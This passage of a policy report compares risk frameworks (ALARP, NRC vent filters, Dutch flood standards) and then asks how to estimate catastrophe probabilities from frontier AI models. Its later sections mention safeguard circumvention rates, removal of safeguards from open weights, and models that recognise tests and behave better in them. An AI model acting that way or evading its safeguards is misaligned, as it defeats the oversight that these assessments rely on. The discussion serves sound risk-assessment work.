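Jones-Lee and Aven applied their argument to a dispute in Norway. The company NOKAS handles cash for private banks and does some work for the central bank. In April 2004, when it was about to move into new premises in Stavanger, robbers attacked one of its existing facilities, took about seven million euros and killed a policeman (Aven and Renn, 2010, *Case Study 2*). The new building stood in a residential area, eight metres from a kindergarten, and the neighbours were alarmed.

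The land was zoned for industry, so the depot's location was not obviously unsuitable. According to Aven (2015), in *Risk Analysis*, the municipality ordered NOKAS to draw up a safety plan for people in the area before it moved, including a report on how those people perceived the risks. Several risk analyses followed, and the company moved in May 2005.

A risk analyst can list ways a robbery might harm the children. The robbers could take hostages, a stray bullet could cross the fence, or a getaway car could hit somebody. Estimating how often any of this would happen is much harder. The 2004 robbery was the largest in Norwegian history, so there was no long series of similar crimes to count. Robbers also choose their targets, and this gang blocked the police station's exit with a burning lorry, a tactic an analyst would not find in the records of ordinary burglaries.

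An economist can't supply the missing frequency either, but could use a break-even analysis to calculate how often a robbery would have to harm a child for a given safeguard to be worth its cost.

The neighbours' fear is harder to deal with. CBA can count it, because parents would presumably pay something to be rid of it, but this values a well-founded fear the same as an unfounded one. Risk analysts usually leave fear out. The municipality asked for a report on perceived risks, which made fear part of the decision without letting it determine the outcome. This seems a sensible use of a framework. An elected council also has a better claim than an analyst to decide how much the fear should count.

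Aven analyses the depot in his textbook, but warns that he simplified it and changed all the figures, so his numbers illustrate a method rather than show how dangerous the depot was. The case also can't show that the framework led to a better decision than the neighbours and the company would have reached without it.

Langdalen's doctoral thesis at the University of Stavanger, *Contributions to risk management*, explains why a case like this needs more than expected values. Going by expected values is rational for someone who holds a large portfolio of risks, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. A national government may hold such a portfolio, but the parents at one kindergarten don't. Langdalen argues that safety and security decisions should give more weight to caution than expected values do.

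### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a framework that inspectors have used for decades. The courts explained this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may refuse a practicable precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

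The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, sorts risks into three bands. It gave approximate boundaries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

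HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, describes what a company must do in the middle band. It must at least follow established good practice. If that isn't enough, it has to consider every further option and adopt all those that are reasonably practicable. To test an option, the company divides its cost by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divides that by the value of preventing a death, which the guidance puts at about £1 million. The result is called the "proportion factor", and a factor of 3 means that the option costs three times as much as its benefit is worth.

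Neither HSE nor the courts have set a formula for deciding when the disproportion is gross, so HSE's inspectors use rules of thumb. For hazardous sites, a company can refuse a measure only if the ratio of its cost to its benefit is above a threshold. The threshold is 1, or possibly 2, when the risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 when the risk is at the upper limit. The nuclear inspectors start from the ratios that HSE gave to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

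Suppose the ten people an explosion at the plant would kill are workers who are always near the vessel. Each worker's yearly risk of dying in an explosion then equals the yearly frequency of explosions. The corrosion-resistant valve costs $60,000 a year.

| | f = 0.0001 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker's yearly risk of death | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly saving from the valve | $180 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
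| Cost divided by saving | 333 | 3.3 | 0.67 |

At the highest f, the risk reaches HSE's upper limit and the valve pays for itself, so the owner must buy it. At the lowest f, the cost is grossly disproportionate by any standard. ALARP and ordinary CBA differ in the middle column. Under CBA, the owner would not buy the valve, because it costs 3.3 times what it saves. An inspector of hazardous sites could well insist on it, since the risk is in the upper part of the tolerable band, but under the nuclear inspectors' factor of 3 the owner would narrowly avoid having to buy it.

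The owner doesn't know which column is right. HSE accepts that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and has a separate provision for such cases that in effect sets the burden of proof in advance. Inspectors apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out the measure confidently. The two engineers' dispute fits this description well, so the owner would probably have to buy the valve.

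Other provisions limit how a company can use a favourable calculation. HSE does not accept a CBA as the sole argument in an ALARP decision, or as a reason to fall below existing standards. Inspectors must judge gross disproportion as a team, and they may consider nearby schools and hospitals and the number of children at risk.

Langdalen criticizes analysts' tendency to examine one measure at a time when they use ALARP. Other parts of the system can offset the effect of a new safeguard, as the maintenance crew does when it cuts off both relief valves.

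### Why pay more than the benefit is worth?

Under a cost-benefit test, the owner stops adding safety measures when the next one would cost more than its benefits are worth, but ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) can require the owner to continue until the cost is several times the benefits. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict in *ALARP*, and their earlier argument about giving uncertainty adequate weight suggests a way to do so.

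A factor of 3 would be hard to defend if everybody knew the frequency and consequences of an accident and agreed on the value of a statistical life, because society would spend £3 million to prevent one death when the same money might prevent three elsewhere. But a company rarely knows these things. If its estimate of the accident frequency could easily be three times too low, a measure that seems to cost three times its benefit may break even.

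The factor then works as a margin on the break-even probability. At a cost of $60,000 a year, the valve passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the pressure exceeds its limit more than once in 30 years. A factor of 3 lowers that threshold to once in 90 years, and a factor of 10 lowers it to once in 300. CBA still supplies the original threshold, and the framework lowers it by an explicit amount to favour safety. Understood this way, the two rules are compatible, and they give the same answer when the uncertainty is small enough to need no margin.

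HSE's version fits this explanation imperfectly. Its factor rises with the size of the risk, not with the uncertainty about it, so a high risk that engineers have measured for decades gets a factor of 10, while a poorly understood risk that looks low gets 1 or 2. One can defend this on other grounds, for instance that people who already bear a high risk have a stronger claim to protection. HSE also asks for "cautious best estimates" in the risk analysis. An analyst who raises the frequency to be safe and then applies the factor counts the same uncertainty twice. A framework built around uncertainty would make the factor depend on the strength of knowledge and apply it to estimates with no caution built in.

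### Filters for American reactors

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, faced a decision of this kind after the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. Operators there struggled to release pressure from the containments, the structures around the reactors meant to keep radioactive material in, and the containments failed. Thirty-one American reactors had similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. In March 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents. It then had to decide whether the vents should also work after a core had melted, and whether they should have filters to trap most of the radioactive material in the escaping steam.

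In *Evaluation of Options*, part of the paper SECY-12-0157 (November 2012), NRC staff compared the costs and benefits for each reactor. They used computer simulations of an accident and a frequency of one core melt per reactor every 50,000 years, based on earlier risk analyses and engineering judgement. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation with one every 5,000 years. The benefits included lower radiation doses for the public and workers, less damage to property outside the plant, and lower costs on the site.

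| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit if a core melts once in 50,000 years | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit if a core melts once in 5,000 years | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
| Core-melt frequency at which benefit equals cost | Once in 19,000 years | Once in 4,200 years |

On the best estimate, both measures fail the test, because the stronger vent costs 2.6 times its benefit and the filtered vent costs 12 times its own. At the higher frequency, the stronger vent passes easily, but the benefit of the filtered vent is still $2.7 million less than its cost. The filtered vent passes by about $350,000 if the NRC also doubles the value it puts on avoiding a unit of radiation dose, as it was then considering.

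The higher frequency matches the worldwide record of core melts that Benjamin and colleagues compiled, so it is more plausible than it may seem. However, the containment held at Three Mile Island, so a filter would have made little difference there.

The size of the loss was also uncertain. In one of the staff's standard simulations, damage outside the plant came to $850 million. In a pessimistic one, where water in the plant captured little of the radioactive material, the total economic cost was $33 billion. A loss that large would raise the filter's property benefit from $0.6 million to $11.6 million per reactor, even at the lower frequency. Some outside parties, however, expected a filtered vent to cost $30 million to $45 million.

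The NRC staff then considered eleven factors that they could not quantify. One was defence in depth, which means having several barriers so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. In an earlier study of a plant with a Mark I containment, the containment had about a 75% chance of failing once the core had melted. Other factors were accidents at several reactors on the same site, which the calculation had omitted, and the fact that most countries with such reactors required filters or planned to. Most of the factors favoured action, though an existing NRC policy on severe accidents favoured no change. The staff concluded that the numbers and the other factors together justified filters, and recommended that the commissioners order them.

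The commissioners did not follow this advice. ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports that in March 2013 they ordered the stronger vents at all 31 reactors but asked the staff for a technical evaluation to support a later rule on filtering. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, puts the vote against ordering filters immediately at 4 to 1. Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane wanted the order, three commissioners preferred slower rulemaking, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order.

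Two years later the staff changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a more detailed risk analysis had given a lower frequency of core damage from a long loss of power. The new analysis traced the sequences of events that lead to a melted core, while the 2012 version used a generic figure. It also showed that pumping in water from outside would protect the containment in many accidents, and plants were already planning to do this. Without a filter, the risk of fatal cancer for people living near a plant was less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal. In the accident the staff examined, neither of the NRC's safety goals would be exceeded even if nobody evacuated.

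The staff therefore proposed a rule on venting and water but not on filters. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against seeking public comment on the filter question, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who had campaigned for filters.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* accuses the commissioners of inconsistency. Svinicki had argued that the chain of failures needed before a filter would be used was too long to happen at an American reactor, yet she and her colleagues had voted unanimously for reliable vents, which would be needed after the same chain of failures. The objection doesn't quite work against the 2012 order, because those vents were meant to help prevent a core from melting, whereas a filter helps only afterwards. It is stronger against the 2013 order, which required vents to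 work after a core had melted, even though that requirement also failed the quantified test.

So the commissioners did depart from the cost-benefit estimates, though less than their staff did. They accepted a measure that cost 2.6 times its estimated benefit and declined to order one that cost 12 times its estimated benefit. The NRC has no rule about gross disproportion, but an inspector using HSE's rules of thumb might have made similar decisions.

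The result also depended on what the NRC chose to measure. Its safety goals concern an individual's risk of dying. If an accident contaminates a district and everyone moves away for good, few people may die, so little of the harm counts against the goals. Satorius acknowledged that filters did better when judged by the area of land left uninhabitable and the number of people affected by long-term protective measures. He added that most other countries seemed to consider filters justified because they would help in a severe accident, without discounting that benefit for how unlikely the accident was. Regulators with much the same engineering evidence reached opposite decisions because their frameworks differed. Satorius's analysis also left out sabotage and terrorism, as the Reactor Safety Study had forty years earlier.

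### Dutch flood standards

The Dutch government combined economic efficiency and individual safety in a more formulaic way. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, a government commission weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the losses from another flood. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, reports that the calculation for Central Holland, the most densely populated area, favoured a yearly flood probability below 8 in a million, or about 1 in 125,000. The commission recommended 1 in 10,000 instead, because the cost-benefit analysis was so uncertain, the dikes would probably have some reserve strength, and a flood would not do the maximum possible damage.

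The legal standards that followed ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 on the most important stretches of coast. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* compares them with a well-known American standard of 1 in 100. The Dutch standards referred to the water level that a dike must withstand, but a dike can also fail at lower levels. According to Dutch Water Sector, the new standards that took effect in January 2017 are based on the probability of a flood from any cause, including dike failure. All the dikes concerned must comply by 2050.

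Westerhof (2019) writes that the government derived two standards for most flood defences, one from the risk to individuals and the other from a social cost-benefit analysis. The individual standard, which is the same everywhere, is that nobody living behind a dike should face a yearly probability of drowning above 1 in 100,000. The Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy* calls this minimum a base level of protection. For the economic standard, Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* calculated the most efficient level of protection for the entire country. The government also considered the risk of many people dying at once. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* states that the strictest of the three perspectives determined the standard.

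A simplified example shows how the criteria interact. Suppose that each extra metre of dike costs k and makes a flood ten times less likely, that a flood does damage D, and that the discount rate is r. If the yearly flood probability is P, the present value of all future damage is PD/r. It pays to keep raising the dike until the next centimetre costs as much as the damage it prevents, which happens when

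P = rk / (2.3 × D),

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. With k at €50 million and r at 3%, the best flood probability is about 1 in 15,000 a year for an area where a flood would do €10 billion of damage, and about 1 in 1,500 where it would do €1 billion.

Now suppose that a flood would drown 2% of the people in either area. To keep each person's risk at 1 in 100,000, the flood probability must be no higher than 1 in 2,000. The economic result for the richer area already meets this limit, so it becomes the standard there. The result for the poorer area is too lax, so that area's standard is 1 in 2,000 instead.

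This arrangement corrects CBA's tendency to give less protection to people whose property is worth less, which many people dislike. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* says more generally that economic optimisation is often not enough where an activity puts people at risk. The minimum also limits the effect of errors in the economics. An analyst who underestimates the damage or chooses too high a discount rate will make the economic standard too lax, but can't push anybody's risk above 1 in 100,000. An error in the flood probabilities or the share of people who drown would still affect that risk.

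The Dutch also left some room for judgement. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* reports that they gave extra consideration to the gas fields in the north and to Schiphol airport, which the risk assessment had not quantified. According to the chapter, the new standards are expected to make a flood with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times less likely.

The Dutch case is easier than the plant or the cash depot because engineers have long records of water levels and broadly agree on how to extrapolate far beyond them to estimate a once-in-10,000-year flood. The standards therefore show that a framework can combine the two methods, but they don't test it where nobody can defend a probability.

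### Can "other factors" justify any result?

A sceptic will say that a framework lets officials ignore any calculation they dislike. If a measure fails the calculation, they can appeal to uncertainty or public concern until it passes. These cases give the sceptic good evidence. The Dutch commission cited uncertainty as a reason to accept a weaker standard than its calculation favoured, while the NRC staff cited it as a reason to demand more protection than their calculation supported. In 2015 Satorius wrote that the staff's earlier discussion of the qualitative factors remained valid, but the same paper dropped the recommendation those factors had supported.

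Several of the eleven factors also overlapped. The NRC staff counted the high chance of containment failure twice, under defence in depth and under the independence of barriers. Splitting one concern into several factors can make it look more important than it is. Another argument, that filters would help the United States keep its stature as a leader in nuclear safety, has nothing to do with how likely or how bad an accident would be.

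The commissioners were worried enough about the agency's use of qualitative factors that, in their 2013 decision, they told the staff to review it. *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses* (Satorius, 2014) came out of that request. The agency had also relied on such factors before the filters case, and NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* covers a range of these earlier orders and rules. The commissioners gave their directions on the subject in March 2015, and that summer the agency was still preparing a plan to carry them out (NRC, 2015).

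Officials would still have discretion if they went by the numbers alone, as a sceptic might prefer. An official could get the result they wanted for the stronger vent by choosing the core-melt frequency, and few outsiders would notice. A separate list of reasons at least lets readers see where officials used judgement. Lempert makes a related case for using the concepts of CBA within a wider decision process, because different groups see a problem such as climate change differently and CBA offers only one way of framing it.

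The objection is still right about frameworks that set no limits. The strongest constraint on officials is a threshold they set before seeing the results. The Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 and HSE's upper limit both apply to every case, so an official can't adjust them to approve a favoured project or reject another. The NRC's safety goals date from 1986 and had the same effect in 2015, whether or not that was a good thing.

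It also helps to cap the weight given to unquantified reasons. HSE's proportion factors set a rough cap, under which a measure costing twice its benefit is probably required and one costing a hundred times its benefit is not. The NRC staff had no such cap, so their method gave them no way to judge whether eleven unquantified factors were enough to outweigh a ratio of 12 to 1.

Officials can go further and translate each factor into the terms of the calculation. The NRC staff drew a break-even chart for the filter, with the frequency of accidents on one axis and their cost on the other. They observed that each factor could move a reactor towards or away from the region where a filter's benefits exceed its cost, but they didn't estimate how far. With those estimates, a commissioner could have asked whether accidents at several reactors on one site, defence in depth and the other factors plausibly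 made the expected loss twelve times larger. A factor that changes neither the frequency nor the cost of accidents would need a separate justification, like the one the Dutch gave for protecting the poorer areas.

It also matters who makes the final judgement. The NRC staff did the analysis and the commissioners voted on it, so the public could see where the two disagreed. If a company analyses its own plant and then applies its own framework, nobody would see such a disagreement, which is one reason HSE has inspectors check the company's case. The record is most useful if it also states what evidence would change the decision. The 2015 reversal was defensible because the staff could point to a lower accident frequency and a cheaper way to protect the containment, both of which were directly relevant to the reasons they had given in 2012.

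## Can the probability of a catastrophe caused by a frontier AI model be estimated?

The NRC staff could change their minds about filters because engineers had produced a better estimate of how often a long loss of power would damage a reactor core. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) would need a similar figure, the probability that the release leads to harm of a given size within a given period.

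People could misuse the model, for instance to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The model could also cause harm through its own actions, by making a serious mistake or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Either way, the regulator has to compare the probability of harm with and without the release, as the plant's owner compared explosion frequencies with and without a second valve. Suppose the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic is 0.3% if terrorists have no help from AI and 1.5% if they have this model. Releasing the model adds 1.2 percentage points if it is the first that can help them, but almost nothing if they can already download an equally helpful one.

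### Why accident records help little

Engineers can estimate a relief valve's failure rate by counting failures, but analysts have no series of AI catastrophes to count. Even if 100 identical models had each run for a year without causing a catastrophe, an analyst could be 95% confident only that each model's yearly probability of causing one was below about 3%. Real models also differ, and a new one may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could.

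In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why engineers' usual fallback, calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts, doesn't help much either. An analyst can look up and combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts of that kind. Developers also keep changing a model through further training, and the model may develop ways of failing that they did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

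### From a hazard to a report card

In an adapted method called PRA for AI, assessors place each probability in a broad band, usually spanning a factor of ten, instead of claiming a precise value. They work through a long list of the AI system's features, including its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold everything else constant, and look for harms that would become possible. These include harms from the system succeeding at a dangerous task or making mistakes in a useful one.

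In an invented example, the assessor reaches "knowledge of cybersecurity" and identifies a hazard: the model could help attackers get into the controls of a power grid. The assessor traces the pathway from the model to the harm, then works backwards from the harm to check for missing steps. The assessor settles on four steps and estimates each one for the coming year.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
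|---|---|
| The model is able to guide such an attack | 0.5 |
| A hostile group tries it and gets past the model's safeguards | 0.1 |
| The attack causes a blackout lasting weeks | 0.05 |
| The blackout kills at least 700 people | 0.2 |

Multiplying these gives 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The framework has six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, so this outcome is at level 3. Its probability falls in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A fixed table gives this combination a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to 9. A colleague who thinks the hostile group is five times as likely to both try and get through would arrive at 1 in 400, which is one band higher and gives a risk level of 5. The two then compare their reasons, and if both estimates remain defensible, they use the higher one.

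The report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of features and for the whole system, along with a chart of six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A separate log lists every scenario with its assumptions and evidence. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessor would enter that as partial evidence for the second step.

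A cost-benefit analyst would learn more from the log than from the card. Risk level 8 covers both a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths (4,000 expected deaths) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million deaths (500,000 expected deaths). Choosing the higher of two estimates also biases an expected value upwards, though it is reasonable when screening for dangers.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede that different assessors may not reproduce each other's results, and that people struggle to distinguish very small probabilities. The method's main strength is that readers can see which of the four numbers came from a test and which from judgement.

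### A model of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to attempt an estimate in money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, the expected yearly loss is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success.

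The chance of success is itself the product of the chances that each necessary step succeeds, because Murray and colleagues assume that an attack fails if any of these steps fails. They first estimated the losses in a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. These sources have gaps because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks.

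The next step links the risk to a model's measured performance on two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues asked how each of the four factors would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve these tasks up to a given difficulty. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how to combine the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from each expert's stated ranges.

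Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues therefore used a language model, playing five different experts, to cover all nine types of attack. One human expert checked its answers for plausibility.

With AI at the level of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the ranges it generated were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

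The human experts' and the language model's estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies its factors, modest disagreements grow quickly, and the two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, if one person thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 10% and another thinks it raises each by 50%, the first will calculate that the expected loss rises by about half, and the second that it becomes five times as large.

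The link to the benchmarks is also weak in places. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase at the October 2025 level, yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could point out which ones are wrong.

### Forecasts of a man-made epidemic

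Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, so forecasters have less evidence. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people with each level of scientific training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of policing and other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

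Righetti considered an AI system that, in a controlled trial, raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make an influenza virus. The system also helps to write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti estimated that, without further precautions, such a system would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. This means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti valued at roughly $100 billion, or some $8 million per death.

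A trial could show whether a system meets the first condition, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti assumed that AI would double the share of science graduates who try to make a virus in a given year, from about 3 to 6 in 100 million, an assumption that no test of a model can confirm.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of opinion. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen possible AI capabilities and for several safeguards. One capability was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.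 The table gives the median expert's answer for that capability, beside Righetti's estimates and those of eleven people who reviewed Righetti's report.

| Yearly probability of an epidemic | Without the AI capability | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers (90% range) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
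| Median expert in the survey | 0.3% | 1.5% |

These figures agree less than they seem to. The survey covers any human-caused epidemic of that size, not only those caused by lone attackers, and the AI capabilities differ between the two studies. Righetti also worked on both studies, so they are not independent. The upper end of Righetti's range with AI is nearly 90 times the lower end, and the survey's median does not show how widely the individual experts disagreed.

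The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. DNA screening is separate from AI safeguards, but the forecast combines their effects, so a regulator can't tell from it how much of the reduction would come from the AI safeguards alone.

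Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk, given this capability, was closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. But an expert who saw the capability arrive five years early might also conclude that the test was easier than it looked, or less relevant to making a weapon. Models have improved greatly since o3, so these forecasts are a dated starting point for a decision in late 2026.

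No comparable calculation is available for harm that an AI model causes by pursuing its own goals. The cyber risk model starts from decades of human crime and the biological risk model from past terrorism, but there is no such history of AI systems acting against their developers.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Every estimate so far begins with a scenario that someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence as the central weakness of AI risk analysis. When a regulator reviews a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems behind that knowledge. Many possible harms from frontier AI have not yet happened and nobody has thought of them, so analysts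 can't assign them probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues call this condition deep ambiguity. It goes further than Knight's uncertainty, in which people can name the possible events but don't know their probabilities. It is also worse than the completeness problem in reactor safety. Rasmussen's team missed some of the ways a core could melt, but everyone agreed that a core melt was the outcome to fear.

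Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency extend the list by writing scenarios about AI, one at a time. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024 it gave insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, including the street corner and wind speed, and told them to estimate their losses. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers to it on the New York subway.

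A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event happens, λ, and its average loss, ξ. The agency would add the result to its total for past events and earlier stories,

expected yearly loss = Σₖ λₖξₖ,

publish the story and the new total, and write the next one.

Suppose the underwriters expect the subway attack once in 1,000 years (λ = 0.001 a year), with a loss of $20 billion (ξ). The story then adds λξ, or $20 million a year, to the total. An analyst who never commissions such stories might still think of this attack, with probability π. If π is 30%, that analyst leaves out (1 − π)λξ, or $14 million a year, on average.

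Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can doubt a frightening story and give it a very low frequency. The procedure can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. A detailed story can also show where someone could have intervened, for instance when the terrorist first asked for the nerve agent.

Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical case for the method assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. This is a strong assumption for events with no record, because underwriters whose estimates were consistently ten times too low would never find out. An attack on one exact corner at one exact hour has practically no chance of happening, so the underwriters must also decide what wider class of events each story represents. If two stories represent overlapping classes, the agency will count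 some losses twice. The total also leaves out whatever nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have speculated a lot may underestimate that remainder. They report no trial of the method on AI, and suggest that trying it is the best way to learn whether it is useful.

Even a long list of scenarios about one model can miss harms that arise from its surroundings, and testing only the model will not reveal them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI belongs to a class of systems whose parts interact so strongly that nobody can predict the whole from the parts. A power cut can bring down the internet, which can cause further power cuts. Similarly, an AI system might control the water supply that cools the data centres on which other AI systems run. Many companies also build their products on the same few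 models, so one flaw can make them all fail together, just as one careless crew disabled both relief valves. Commercial pressure may also lead companies to use a model in hospitals or markets before anyone has worked out how to do so safely.

The argument is right about the limits of testing a model by itself, but it doesn't rule out analysing how the model could cause harm once in use. Nuclear reactors also depend on an outside power grid, and risk analysts routinely include grid failure in their analyses. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise give assessors a list of ways harm can spread through society, although they expect most estimates for those steps to rest on structured judgement. But engineers know how a reactor is connected to the grid, whereas the uses of a general-purpose model keep changing after its release.

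### Is a rough number better than none?

Murray and colleagues reply to the sceptics that a published number lets experts identify where they disagree. Two experts may agree on every input to the cyber model except the number of attackers. If they had only called the risk "high" or "low", they would have had to guess why they disagreed. Savage argued that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities, and a regulator who gives no number does the same.

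This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but correcting them also requires evidence. Cyberattacks happen every day, so insurers and police can check within a year or two whether ransomware has become more common. The forecast that AI would not match top virologists until after 2030 was equally easy to correct because someone ran the test.

The probability of an epidemic is much harder to check. If it were 1.5% a year, there would still be a 47% chance of no such epidemic in fifty years, compared with 86% if it were 0.3%. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by less than two to one. For risks like this, other experts can criticize the reasoning behind an estimate long before events can show whether it was right.

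### What tests can measure

Testers can measure a model's capabilities better than the other parts of a risk estimate. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Controlled trials can also show how much a model helps people with a real task. These results are lower limits on what a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to use it. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that a failed attempt to bring out a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Results also go out of date when a developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

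Testers can also count how often people get past a particular safeguard. The result applies only to the methods they tried and the time they had, and attackers may later find better methods. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can retrain it to remove safeguards built into the model itself.

Tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, but only in a limited sense. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 0.3%. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still misbehave nearly 3,000 times a day. Almost all of those failures might be harmless, but the test cannot be used to estimate the probability that one of them leads to a catastrophe. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so they may behave better in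 tests than in use.

Attackers' intentions, defenders' responses and the way harm spreads through society remain deeply uncertain, as does everything that nobody has thought to test. If tests proved that the model can guide the attackers in the invented attack on the power grid, the first probability would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the estimate would double to 1 in 1,000. If one expert then put the chance that a hostile group tries and gets past the safeguards at 1% and another put it at 50%, their estimates would be 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. Proof that the model could not guide the attackers would reduce the estimate to zero, but this is the hardest result for a test to give, because a test can only set a lower limit on what a model can do.

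## What must happen before a frontier model is released, and what review would a mandate face?

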